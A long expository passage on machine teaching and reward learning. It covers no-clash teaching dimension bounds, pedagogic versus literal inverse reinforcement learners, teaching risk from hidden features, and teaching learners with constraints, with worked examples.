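This is about 150 examples for d = 2. But they knew of no class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, and asked whether one exists. They report that there are none among finite "maximum" classes, which have as many rules as their VC dimension permits.

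The recursive dimension is already known to exceed the VC dimension for some classes. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) presents one, due to Manfred Warmuth, with VC dimension 2 and recursive dimension 3. It has ten rules over five points, numbered 1 to 5 around a circle. Five of the rules each mark two neighbouring points, such as 1 and 2. The other five each mark two neighbours and the point opposite them, such as 1, 2 and 4.

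Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to settle the question for all finite classes. For a class of VC dimension d, they look for sets of d labelled points that fit exactly one rule. They assign each such set to its rule, remove those rules, and repeat the search among the rest. Two rules can't clash, because the examples for the rule removed first exclude the other. If both are removed in the same round, each rule's examples exclude the other. In their worked example, a class of ten rules with VC dimension 2, the procedure removes three rules in each of the first three rounds and the last rule in the fourth.

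This procedure removes rules in rounds, as soon as a few examples identify them among the remaining rules, just as recursive teaching does. If it always worked, it would also show that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, which is false for Warmuth's class.

The error is in their second lemma, which states that every round has at least one set of d labelled points that fits exactly one rule. In Warmuth's class, d is 2, and there are ten pairs of points with four labellings each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues list all the rules, and counting them shows that each of these 40 labelled pairs fits two or three rules, so the procedure can't remove any rules in the first round.

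Liu and Li argue that if every labelled pair fitted at least two rules, the VC dimension would have to be higher than 2. That follows only if a single third point separates the rules whatever the labels on the first two. Points 1 and 2 have no such third point. Only two rules mark both of them, and these differ only on point 4. The two rules that mark neither are the one that marks 3 and 4 and the one that marks 4 and 5, so point 4 can't separate them.

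The claim may still be true despite the gap in the proof. Kirkpatrick and colleagues show that Warmuth's class has a no-clash dimension of 2, the same as its VC dimension, by giving two examples for each rule. But the 2 April 2026 version of Liu and Li's paper doesn't prove the inequality, and Khazaliya and Kuske still describe the general question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (October 2026). They prove the inequality for one family of classes, in which each rule picks out a point and its neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines, and they show that two examples per rule are always enough for these classes.

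### Networks that invent codes

Milli and colleagues studied teaching with no rule against codes. A teacher neural network saw a concept and chose examples, and a student neural network had to work out the concept from them. In one version, they trained both networks together to reduce the student's errors. In the other, they first trained the student on random examples of each concept, then held it fixed while they trained the teacher to choose two examples.

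In one task, a teacher had to convey a rectangle to a student using points. The student could find the rectangle from two points both when it was trained jointly with the teacher and when it was trained first, but with joint training the points had no clear relation to the rectangle. When the teacher was trained second, it chose points near opposite corners, and the student stretched its guess to fit them. Goldman and Kearns's classical teaching set for a rectangle has six examples. A learner that picks the smallest rectangle containing the points needs only two opposite corners, and extra points inside wouldn't change its guess.

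In another task, the concept was a combination of properties, and the examples were pictures of shapes. A good pair of pictures has only the required properties in common. For "red", this could be a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The teacher trained after the student chose such pairs 87% of the time. Random pairs met this standard 36% of the time, and pairs from joint training never did. In a third task, the concepts were categories of animals, and the teacher trained after the student always chose two pictures whose most specific shared category was the target. Joint training managed this at most 20% of the time, less often than random choice.

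These results all come from simulation, but Milli and colleagues also tested the second kind of teacher on people and found smaller gains. Among 80 people who learned the combinations of properties, those who saw the teacher's examples classified 76% of new pictures correctly, compared with 71% for those who saw random ones. Another 60 people had to learn which two line lengths were typical of a concept. They got 18% of the concepts right with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Many seemed to expect one typical length rather than two. Milli and colleagues didn't show people the examples from joint training, so the human results don't measure how much harm a code does.

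Training the student first works because the student learns without a teacher with which it could develop a code. It learns to interpret examples based on how the concepts relate to ordinary examples, and this interpretation is fixed before the teacher starts to learn. The student must also stay fixed while the teacher trains. When Milli and colleagues trained the student on random examples and then continued with joint training, the lessons were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

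### From yes-or-no rules to rewards

Milli and colleagues leave teaching through demonstrations to future work, but part of the theory of collusion applies there too. Kirkpatrick and colleagues state their theorem for rules that label each point yes or no, though their proof uses only whether an example fits a rule. The proof therefore also works when the rules are reward functions, the examples are state-action pairs, and a pair fits a reward function if the action is optimal in that state under that function.

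A collusion-free pair therefore cannot do what the code of starting cells did. If two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state, any demonstration for one also fits the other, so the two clash whatever the teacher shows. In a single environment, then, collusion-free teaching can convey at most which actions are optimal. The same limit applies to learners that rely only on the evidence in optimal demonstrations.

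Within that limit, Goldman and Mathias's condition still permits lessons that few people would regard as fair. Suppose that a household robot has to learn whether its owner prefers tea or coffee, and whether the owner likes the window open or shut. A learner that only discards inconsistent rewards needs one demonstration of each preference. A no-clash teacher can manage with one in total:

- making tea stands for tea and a shut window;
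- shutting the window stands for coffee and a shut window;
- making coffee stands for coffee and an open window;
- opening the window stands for tea and an open window.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduce no-clash teaching with a small class that has exactly this structure. A guest who didn't know the convention and showed the robot only how to make tea would also teach it to keep the window shut. SCOT avoids such conventions because it is designed to cover every constraint with evidence. A reward learner designed for informative demonstrations, such as Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL, depends on an assumption about how the teacher chooses them.

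The results on VC dimension are harder to transfer. One can turn a reward into a yes-or-no rule by asking, for each state and action, whether the action is optimal. But a teacher who demonstrates only optimal behaviour can give only positive examples, where the answer is yes. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) describes a family of classes for which two examples per rule are enough when negative examples are allowed, but no fixed number is enough when every example must be positive. So even a correct proof that the no-clash dimension never exceeds the VC dimension would not by itself limit the number of demonstrations needed.

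## Reward learners that expect chosen demonstrations

Suppose a robot is learning how long a detour its owner will take for shade. On different routes, the shaded path takes one, two, three or four minutes longer than the sunny one. The owner shows the robot a single walk with a two-minute detour, which fits an owner whose limit is two, three or four minutes. A literal learner, which treats demonstrations as ordinary good behaviour, has no reason to prefer any of these limits. A pedagogic learner assumes that the owner chose the walk to inform it. An owner with a limit of three or four minutes could have ruled out more limits by showing a longer detour, so the learner concludes that the limit is probably two minutes.

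A literal learner would need to see a second walk, in which the owner refuses a three-minute detour, to reach the same conclusion. The pedagogic learner doesn't need that walk because it assumes the teacher chose the first one to be informative, which may be wrong.

### Scoring a reward by how well it would have been taught

Brown and Niekum add this assumption to Bayesian IRL. Their algorithm, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), scores a candidate reward R against a set of demonstrations D as follows:

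$$P(D \mid R) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-\lambda \cdot \text{infoGap}(D,R)\big) \cdot \prod_{(s,a) \in D} P\big((s,a) \mid R\big)$$

The product on the right is the usual likelihood, which is high if the demonstrated actions are good ones under R. The factor in front of it is new. To calculate the information gap, the program

1. finds the optimal policy for R and the half-spaces that define its behavioural equivalence class;
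2. runs SCOT to find a teaching set for R, and keeps only as many of its demonstrations as D contains;
3. measures how closely the half-spaces from D match those of the class, by comparing their angles, and does the same for SCOT's demonstrations;
4. takes the absolute difference between the two results.

A reward therefore gets a low score if a teacher with that reward would have chosen better demonstrations. The number λ sets how strongly the learner believes that the teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative. With λ = 0, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

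Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a row of orange, white and black states where the agent has two actions. They show the learner one walk that is optimal under several different policies. Ordinary Bayesian IRL gives all these policies the same likelihood. BIO-IRL favours the policy of someone who likes orange and black equally and prefers both to white. A teacher who liked black best would instead have shown the most informative walk for that preference, which starts at the far left and goes all the way to the right.

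They also tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which a ball has to go from somewhere on a table into one of four bins at the corners. The reward had five features, one for each bin and one for the table. SCOT chose demonstrations for each of 50 random rewards, and BIO-IRL and ordinary Bayesian IRL both received them one at a time. BIO-IRL learned more from them, measured by policy loss and the share of wrong actions.

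This is the most favourable test possible for BIO-IRL, because it interprets demonstrations by comparing them with what SCOT would have chosen, and here SCOT did choose them. The experiment shows how much a correct assumption about the teacher can help, but not whether the assumption suits human teachers.

BIO-IRL's extra factor also can't help the learner distinguish between rewards in the same equivalence class. The information gap depends on R only through its optimal policy, so two rewards with the same optimal actions have the same gap. The factor may still help the learner reach the right class sooner.

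### Demonstrations that sacrifice some reward

SCOT's teacher always behaves optimally, but *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a teacher who accepts a slightly worse result can sometimes convey more. The paper treats reward learning as a game between a human, who knows the reward, and a robot, which doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

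In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot starts out thinking that every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more, and that the robot expects the human simply to make the most valuable items:

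| Human makes | Worth | Robot infers and makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ below 0.5, so 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ = 0.5, so 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 in the demonstration, the human gains 4.10 afterwards. The best demonstration is therefore not the best performance.

Once the robot expects this, the two players settle on a rule in which the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. This is almost exactly the range in which 50 of each is the robot's best choice. Optimal behaviour would have shown only whether θ was above or below 0.5, so a teacher can convey how strong a preference is by performing slightly worse.

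Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid. The human steers for the first half of the time, and the robot then continues alone from a random position. Finding the best demonstration exactly would be too slow, so their program picks the path τ that solves

$$\max_\tau \;\; w \cdot \phi(\tau) \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_w - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) is the path's feature counts, and φ_w is the average counts the robot would expect from someone with weights w. The human gives up some reward to choose a path whose counts are closer to φ_w, and η sets how much that closeness matters relative to reward. In the illustrated example, the optimal demonstration goes straight to the area with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about other areas. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward.

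The comparison covered 500 random rewards, with three features and with ten. The robot lost less return after instructive demonstrations than after optimal ones, and the reward it inferred was closer to the true one. A program played the human, and the robot was still a literal learner, so the whole gain came from better teaching.

The result also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the path, and one that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish rewards with the same best path. The human's lessons worked best when the robot expected good behaviour with some mistakes.

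If people do teach like this, a robot that expects ordinary good behaviour is misreading them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) therefore solves the game for a robot that expects teaching. In one of its kitchen examples, the human wants soup, but the robot believes the goal is salad. The human does nothing for one turn. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its belief, but a pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup.

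With four possible recipes and a human who occasionally made mistakes, the team cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected teaching. They succeeded 46% of the time when the human acted as an ordinary expert and the robot was literal. Both players changed between these conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the robot's assumption. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made the calculation much faster and found teaching and pedagogic interpretation in larger games too. In both papers, the simulated human behaves as the robot's model predicts.

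### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when a robot's model of the person is wrong. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on pavement and tries to learn whether it may also walk on grass by watching a person walk to a goal. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on grass or pavement, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

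Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot then lowers that probability to 1/3, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If the person was literal and grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot has ruled out the truth because of a coin toss. If the person was teaching and the robot is literal, the robot is only less certain than it could have been.

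Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. They rank the four possible pairings by the payoff that the human and the robot share. From best to worst, with ties allowed, the order is:

1. a teaching human with a pedagogic robot;
2. a teaching human with a literal robot;
3. a literal human with a literal robot;
4. a literal human with a pedagogic robot.

The proof compares each pairing of human and robot with the next one down in the ranking. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best robot for a teaching human, so a literal robot can't do better with that human. The teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because the purpose of the teaching is to improve that robot's performance. The literal robot is by definition the best robot for a literal human, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that human. Therefore, on any task, a pedagogic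 robot with a literal human does no better than a literal robot with a teaching human.

But the ranking doesn't settle which robot to build. A designer can choose the robot but not the person, so the useful comparison is between two robots with the same person. The pedagogic robot ranks higher with teachers and the literal robot ranks higher with everyone else, but the ranking doesn't show by how much. For example, payoffs of 100, 60, 50 and 49 fit the ranking, and they make the pedagogic robot the better choice unless more than about 98% of people are literal.

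The stronger argument for the literal robot comes from Milli and Dragan's test on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people walked through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group was paid only for their own points. The other group also earned a bonus that depended on how well someone else did after seeing their demonstration.

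As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot inferred the right reward slightly less often than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage with these people, as it did in simulations with model humans.

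One reason is that people differed in how they taught. The literal model fit 89.7% of people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so these differences can't be the whole explanation. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

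A more accurate model of people didn't fix the problem. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either one, but a robot that used it inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan argue that predicting behaviour and inferring its cause are different skills, and prove with a small numerical example that a model can be better at the first and worse at the second. (They misprint one figure, which should be (1/3)(2/3)² instead of (1/3)(2/3)³. With the printed figure, the example would prove the opposite.)

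The example is weaker than it looks, because its learner considers two causes equally likely even though one is twice as common in the data. If the learner's prior matched the data, the model that predicts better would also infer better. The general point still holds, because a model can get better at predicting details unrelated to the reward, such as how often people loop over the same tile.

A robot could also look for signs that it is being taught before assuming so. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial tutor picks coloured balls, and purple ones are the most common. If the tutor picks them less often than expected five times in a row, the learner infers that the tutor is avoiding them on purpose. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) proposes a learner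 that practises inferring its own goals from its own behaviour, on the assumption that the teacher's mind works the same way. That assumption is much more likely to hold for two copies of a program than for a person and a robot.

### When a literal robot cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot with an example in which a human working with a literal robot has no way to get what they want. The human and the robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

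Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. For the tall shape, either placement is fine, so a literal human would choose the side half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side a literal robot believes in it with probability

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12 (1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is below 1/3, this is below 1/2, and the robot builds the tall shape whatever the human does. A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have signalled it by placing the block on top. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and the human can get either shape without losing any reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible strategy for the whole game.

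They suggest that this answers Milli and Dragan, because a pedagogic robot responds more to what people do even if its model of them is wrong. But in their own example it can respond too much. A literal human who wants the tall shape will place a block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. If the robot's initial belief matches how often people want each shape, the chances of success are as follows:

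| Initial belief in the wide shape | Literal robot, any human | Pedagogic robot, teaching human | Pedagogic robot, literal human | Share of teachers at which the robots do equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 100% | 55% | 78% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 70% | 100% | 65% | 14% |

These figures are not in the paper, but they follow from its set-up. Which robot is better depends on how many people teach and how unusual their wishes are. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's case is strongest for a person with an unusual wish who uses the robot repeatedly, since that person can learn how it interprets their moves. With the literal robot, no move works, so there is nothing to learn. The example was computed without human participants, so we don't know how easily people would learn this.

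### Evidence or code?

A pedagogic learner can violate Goldman and Mathias's condition that further examples agreeing with the learner's conclusion must not change it. Suppose the owner who likes shade is equally likely to have a limit of one, two, three or four minutes, and refuses a four-minute detour. A literal learner rules out the four-minute limit and considers the other three equally likely. BIO-IRL, with λ = 100 as in the ball-sorting test, gives the three-minute limit a probability of 75% and the two-minute limit 22%, because the walk with this refusal is one of the two that SCOT would choose to teach a limit of three.

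The owner then accepts a two-minute detour, as someone with a three-minute limit would. Yet BIO-IRL's probability for three minutes drops to 26%, and two minutes rises to 74%. The owner's two examples are now not the ideal pair for teaching either limit. The ideal pair for three minutes would include accepting a three-minute detour instead of a two-minute one, and the ideal pair for two minutes would include refusing a three-minute detour instead of a four-minute one. BIO-IRL gives two minutes the higher probability because, when it compares angles, the second difference is smaller.

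The learner can change its conclusion in this way only because the lesson was incomplete. If the owner had accepted three minutes and refused four, only one limit would have fitted, and no further consistent walk could have changed the conclusion. A different pedagogic learner could be collusion-free even with short lessons. If it always chose the lowest limit that fits, "accepts two minutes" would teach a limit of two, and no walk consistent with that limit would change its conclusion. BIO-IRL isn't collusion-free because it evaluates the set of demonstrations as a whole, so a redundant walk counts against the reward it was meant to confirm.

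The owner's choice of walk is still evidence rather than a code. If the owner chooses walks to inform the robot, an owner with a two-minute limit is more likely to show a two-minute detour, and a learner that ignored this would waste information. The robot doesn't need an agreed list of meanings, because it can work out what each walk means from what the walk rules out and from the assumption that the owner is trying to help. But the evidence is only as good as that assumption. If the owner took the two-minute detour because it was on the way to work, the robot has changed its estimate for no good reason. Goldman and Mathias's condition protects against this error.

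The distinction is less clear when teacher and learner each reason about the other without a fixed starting point. Fisac and colleagues note that a human could press a blue button to ask for a red object and a red button to ask for a blue one. If teacher and learner both expect this, neither has a reason to change, so it is as stable as the natural pairing. BIO-IRL avoids such arbitrary pairings by starting from what each demonstration rules out. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise start from the behaviour of a literal human, which they consider a natural focal point for both teacher and learner.

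Even so, their blocks can come close to a code. When the robot strongly expects the tall shape, a literal robot will build it after either move, so someone who wants that shape has no practical reason to place a block on top. In the calculation, the human does so only because the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, slightly more often after a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the more reliable that robot is, the closer to perfectly rational the human has to be for the signal to work. Few people would work this out themselves, so someone would probably have to tell them how the robot interprets a block at the side.

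## When the learner's features, constraints or world model differ from the teacher's

A pedagogic learner goes wrong if it misjudges why the teacher chose a demonstration. A learner can also go wrong because it can't see what the teacher sees, can't do what the teacher does, or gets different effects from the same actions. SCOT's teaching sets assume that teacher and learner are alike in all three respects. When they aren't, a demonstration of optimal behaviour can teach less than one of mediocre behaviour.

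### Features the learner cannot see

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, illustrate the first problem with a row of five cells:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward** | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent starts in a random cell and has to move left or right at every step. The optimal policy is to go right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The learner has a sensor only for the middle cell. It learns by feature matching, looking for a policy with the same discounted feature counts as the demonstrations.

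A policy that goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2 visits the middle cell exactly as often as the optimal policy, so the learner can't tell them apart and may settle on either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average return is 6.20 for the optimal policy and −6.20 for the other.

A demonstration that aims for a smaller return limits how badly the learner can do. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, the learner may alternate between cells 3 and 2 instead, for a return of −2.09 rather than 2.09. Haug and colleagues therefore consider this the better lesson in the worst case. It is no better on average if the learner is equally likely to pick either policy, since both lessons then average zero.

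No demonstration can guarantee this learner a positive return, because every policy has a mirror image that visits the middle cell equally often and has the opposite return. More walks don't help, since the learner can already match the teacher in the one feature it sees.

A learner that infers weights from inequalities has the same problem. The teacher's move from cell 2 towards the middle implies that the middle cell is worth at least zero, and the move from cell 4 away from the middle implies that it is worth at most zero. The learner therefore concludes that the middle cell, the only thing it can perceive, is worth zero.

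### Teaching risk

Haug and colleagues measure how serious such a gap is. Let A be the matrix that turns the true features φ(s) into the features the learner sees, Aφ(s), and scale the teacher's weights w* to length 1. The teaching risk is

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{\lVert v \rVert \le 1,\; Av = 0} \; w^* \cdot v$$

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in feature counts that the learner can't notice. The teaching risk is the most reward that an unnoticeable change of length 1 can make or lose, and it lies between 0 and 1. (*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses the same term for something else, a measure of how far the learned parameters are from the target.)

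If the learner simply lacks some features, the teaching risk is the length of the missing features' weight vector divided by the length of the full weight vector. For a robot whose true weights are −1 for grass, −2 for gravel and −5 for mud, the full vector has length √30, or 5.48. A robot that can't detect grass has a teaching risk of 1/5.48, or 0.18, and one that can't detect mud has a teaching risk of 0.91. In the row of five cells, the whole reward is hidden from the learner, so the risk is 1.

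The main theorem turns this into a limit on lost return. If the learner's feature counts are within ε of the teacher's, as far as the learner can see, then

$$\big| w^* \cdot (\mu_{\pi_T} - \mu_{\pi_L}) \big| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*) \cdot \text{diam}$$

Here π_T and π_L are the teacher's and learner's policies, and diam is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that has no hidden part.

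The proof divides the difference in feature counts into a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w* has length 1, it lowers the reward by no more than that. The hidden part is at most as long as the diameter, and each unit of its length lowers the reward by at most ρ. More demonstrations reduce ε by giving the learner a better estimate of the teacher's counts, but they don't change the bound on the hidden part.

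A second environment can reveal the weight of a feature that the first one lacked, such as mud, but only to a robot that can detect the feature.

The bound is often far too pessimistic because it allows for every change in counts that the learner couldn't notice, including changes that no policy could produce. Suppose the learner in the row gets a second sensor, for cell 5. The teaching risk falls only from 1 to 0.77, but ordinary demonstrations are now enough because no other policy visits cell 5 as often as the optimal one does.

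Haug and colleagues' simulations show the same thing. They used 20×20 grids with 100 features and let each learner observe between 1 and 100 random combinations of those features. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less, but many did well even at a fairly high risk. Learners did better when the discount factor was high, since a patient learner can take longer to find a good area.

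*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a related result from three runs of a simulated task with continuous states. The three features least exercised in the data had true weights of 8, 3 and 8, but fixing all three weights at 1 did almost no harm. These weights were wrong rather than missing, but here too the harm depended on what the agent had occasion to do in its environment, which the teaching risk does not account for.

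Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can consider, but their proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment with several features, this set has corners, and a policy at a corner can stay optimal when a small part of the reward is hidden. The demonstrations may therefore still look optimal to a learner that can't detect a feature of little importance, and the learner may lose no reward.

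### Teaching features before demonstrating

Since demonstrations can't reduce the teaching risk, Haug and colleagues let the teacher first add features to those the learner can observe. This could mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list of features, because if it could add any feature, the best choice would be the reward itself, which would make teaching unnecessary.

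Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds:

1. For each feature on the list, calculate what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. Teach the feature that lowers the risk the most.
3. Give demonstrations, and let the learner find a policy that matches them in its improved view.

In the row of five cells, the first feature would be either end cell, each of which lowers the risk to 0.77. Adding the other end cell lowers it to 0.45, and adding cells 2 and 4 lowers it to 0.32 and then 0. A teacher who watched the learner's performance could stop after the first feature, because a sensor for either end cell makes the optimal policy the only one that matches.

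In a simulated grid with a few very good and very bad areas, TRGREEDY usually started with one of those. In 100 larger random grids, with 70 features to choose from, learners did clearly better with its choices than with random ones. A rival method simulated the learner with each possible feature and picked the one that led to the best performance. It did slightly better, but it took much longer to run and required information about how the learner learns, whereas TRGREEDY requires only the true weights and what the learner can't see.

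When the teacher or the learner is a person, it is still hard for the teacher to know what the learner can't see. The available human evidence comes from classification rather than rewards. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), a program taught people categories by revealing labelled examples. For a given teacher error rate, provided it wasn't too high, students were more accurate when the program's representation of which objects are alike was closer to their own.

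*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with features that the demonstrations neglect, which are easy to confuse with missing features. If people keep a cup upright, its angle varies little across their demonstrations, whereas a feature they ignored or found too hard to control varies widely. The robot uses this variation to work out which features it has too little information about, describes them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered the reward better this way than with random requests.

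More data solves this problem because the robot can already measure the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should resolve such gaps, likewise assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. The robot can't detect that a feature varies widely if the feature isn't on that list.

### Demonstrations the learner cannot follow

A learner may see everything that matters and still be unable or unwilling to copy the teacher. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) mention a robot that teaches a vegetarian to cook by demonstrating roast chicken. They study the problem in a grid where the agent collects stars, worth 1 each, and pluses, worth 0.9. Objects reappear as soon as the agent collects them, so the optimal policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. But the learner must avoid certain green cells, which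 are next to the stars.

A simplified version shows why the optimal demonstration fails. Suppose the learner can't go near any star, and ignore the time spent walking. With a discount factor of 0.99, the teacher's discounted counts are 100 stars and no pluses. The learner looks for the policy within its constraints whose counts are closest to these:

| Learner's policy | Stars | Pluses | Distance from the teacher's counts | Return |
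|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Stay at a plus | 0 | 100 | 141 | 90 |

The learner collects nothing, because the teacher collected no pluses and collecting any would make the learner's behaviour less like the teacher's. If the teacher instead demonstrates staying at a plus, which is only the second-best behaviour under the teacher's own reward, the learner copies it and its return rises from 0 to 90.

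More demonstrations with stars would not help, because they provide no evidence of what a plus is worth. A learner that knew both weights could plan within its own constraints and would go to the plus unaided. Demonstrations can therefore fix this failure, but only if they show the options open to the learner.

If the teacher knows the learner's constraints and they are strict, Tschiatschek and colleagues have the teacher demonstrate the policy with the highest return among those the learner can carry out. When the constraints are linear, the teacher can find this policy with a linear programme. The gain over ordinary teaching is the return of this policy minus the return of the feasible policy closest to the teacher's optimum, and it can't be negative.

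Other learners treat their constraints as preferences and weigh them against matching the teacher. The teacher then has to choose a demonstration by predicting the learner's response:

$$\max_{\pi_T} \; \text{return}(\pi_L) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_L = \text{Learn}(\pi_T)$$

This problem has the same form as Zhu's machine teaching problem. Tschiatschek and colleagues replace the learner's optimisation with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, and then search for the best demonstration step by step. The search can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so they run it from two starting points.

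They tested the method in simulation on ten random 10×10 grids, with yellow cells near the pluses as well as green cells near the stars. Five learners avoided more and more of the surroundings, and all of them gave their preferences twice the weight they gave to matching the teacher. Their average rewards were:

| What the learner avoids | Ordinary demonstrations | Learner-aware demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
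| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Green cells and their neighbours | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also cells two away from green, and yellow cells | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also neighbours of yellow cells | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also cells two away from yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The advantage disappears when the learner gives much more weight to matching the teacher than to its preferences. When the weight on matching was ten times larger, every learner earned between 8.3 and 8.5 with either kind of demonstration.

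In two of the other settings, the learner with no preferences earned less with the learner-aware teacher, 0.93 instead of 5.67 in one and 6.00 instead of 7.99 in the other. That teacher could have given the ordinary demonstrations, and one of the search's two starting points was the policy that a learner infers from them. The lower figures must therefore come from a failure of the search or a mistake in the table.

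### When the teacher does not know the constraints

A teacher who doesn't know the constraints can discover them from the learner's responses. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose two algorithms for this. Both assume that the constraints are strict and that the teacher can measure the learner's feature counts exactly after each lesson.

In the first, ADAWARE-VOL, the teacher starts by assuming that the learner can do anything, and demonstrates the best policy. The learner responds with the closest counts it can achieve. Because the set of achievable counts is convex, the learner cannot achieve any counts on the demonstration's side of the plane that passes through its response at right angles to the line between response and demonstration. The teacher rules out that region and demonstrates the best policy that remains.

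In the simplified example, this takes two rounds. The teacher first demonstrates collecting 100 stars, and the learner collects nothing. The teacher concludes that the learner can't collect stars and demonstrates collecting 100 pluses, which the learner matches. In general, the algorithm stops when the learner comes within ε of the demonstration, and the learner's return is then within ε of the best it could achieve. The number of rounds can be large, since the guaranteed upper bound grows as the number of constraints raised to the power of the number of reward features.

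ADAWARE-LIN demonstrates something slightly better than the learner's last attempt. It moves the learner's counts in the direction of the reward weights, as far as any policy can achieve. In the example, the first demonstration has about 53 stars and 47 pluses. The learner can't collect the stars but matches the pluses. In the next two rounds, the learner reaches 72 and then 85 pluses, so the gap to the best possible result almost halves each time. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the learner improves in every round as long as the teacher can find a large enough step.

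In the simulations, both algorithms quickly came to perform almost as well as a teacher who knew the learner's constraints, and much better than a cautious teacher who assumed that the learner had all the constraints in the test. ADAWARE-VOL lost a little of its gain in later rounds because the program only approximated the learner's response.

### Copying a teacher who sees more

Recent work on training robots deals with a similar mismatch. A teacher program with access to the full state of a simulation learns a task, and a student with only a camera then copies the teacher. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells and the student sees only the three in front of it. The teacher never needs to turn to see more of the maze, so its demonstrations don't show the student how to do this.

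If two situations look the same to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, no student policy can match the teacher in both. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher inimitable and notes that the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher goes left around some obstacles and right around others, for reasons the student can't see, more demonstrations only give the student a better estimate of how often the teacher goes left.

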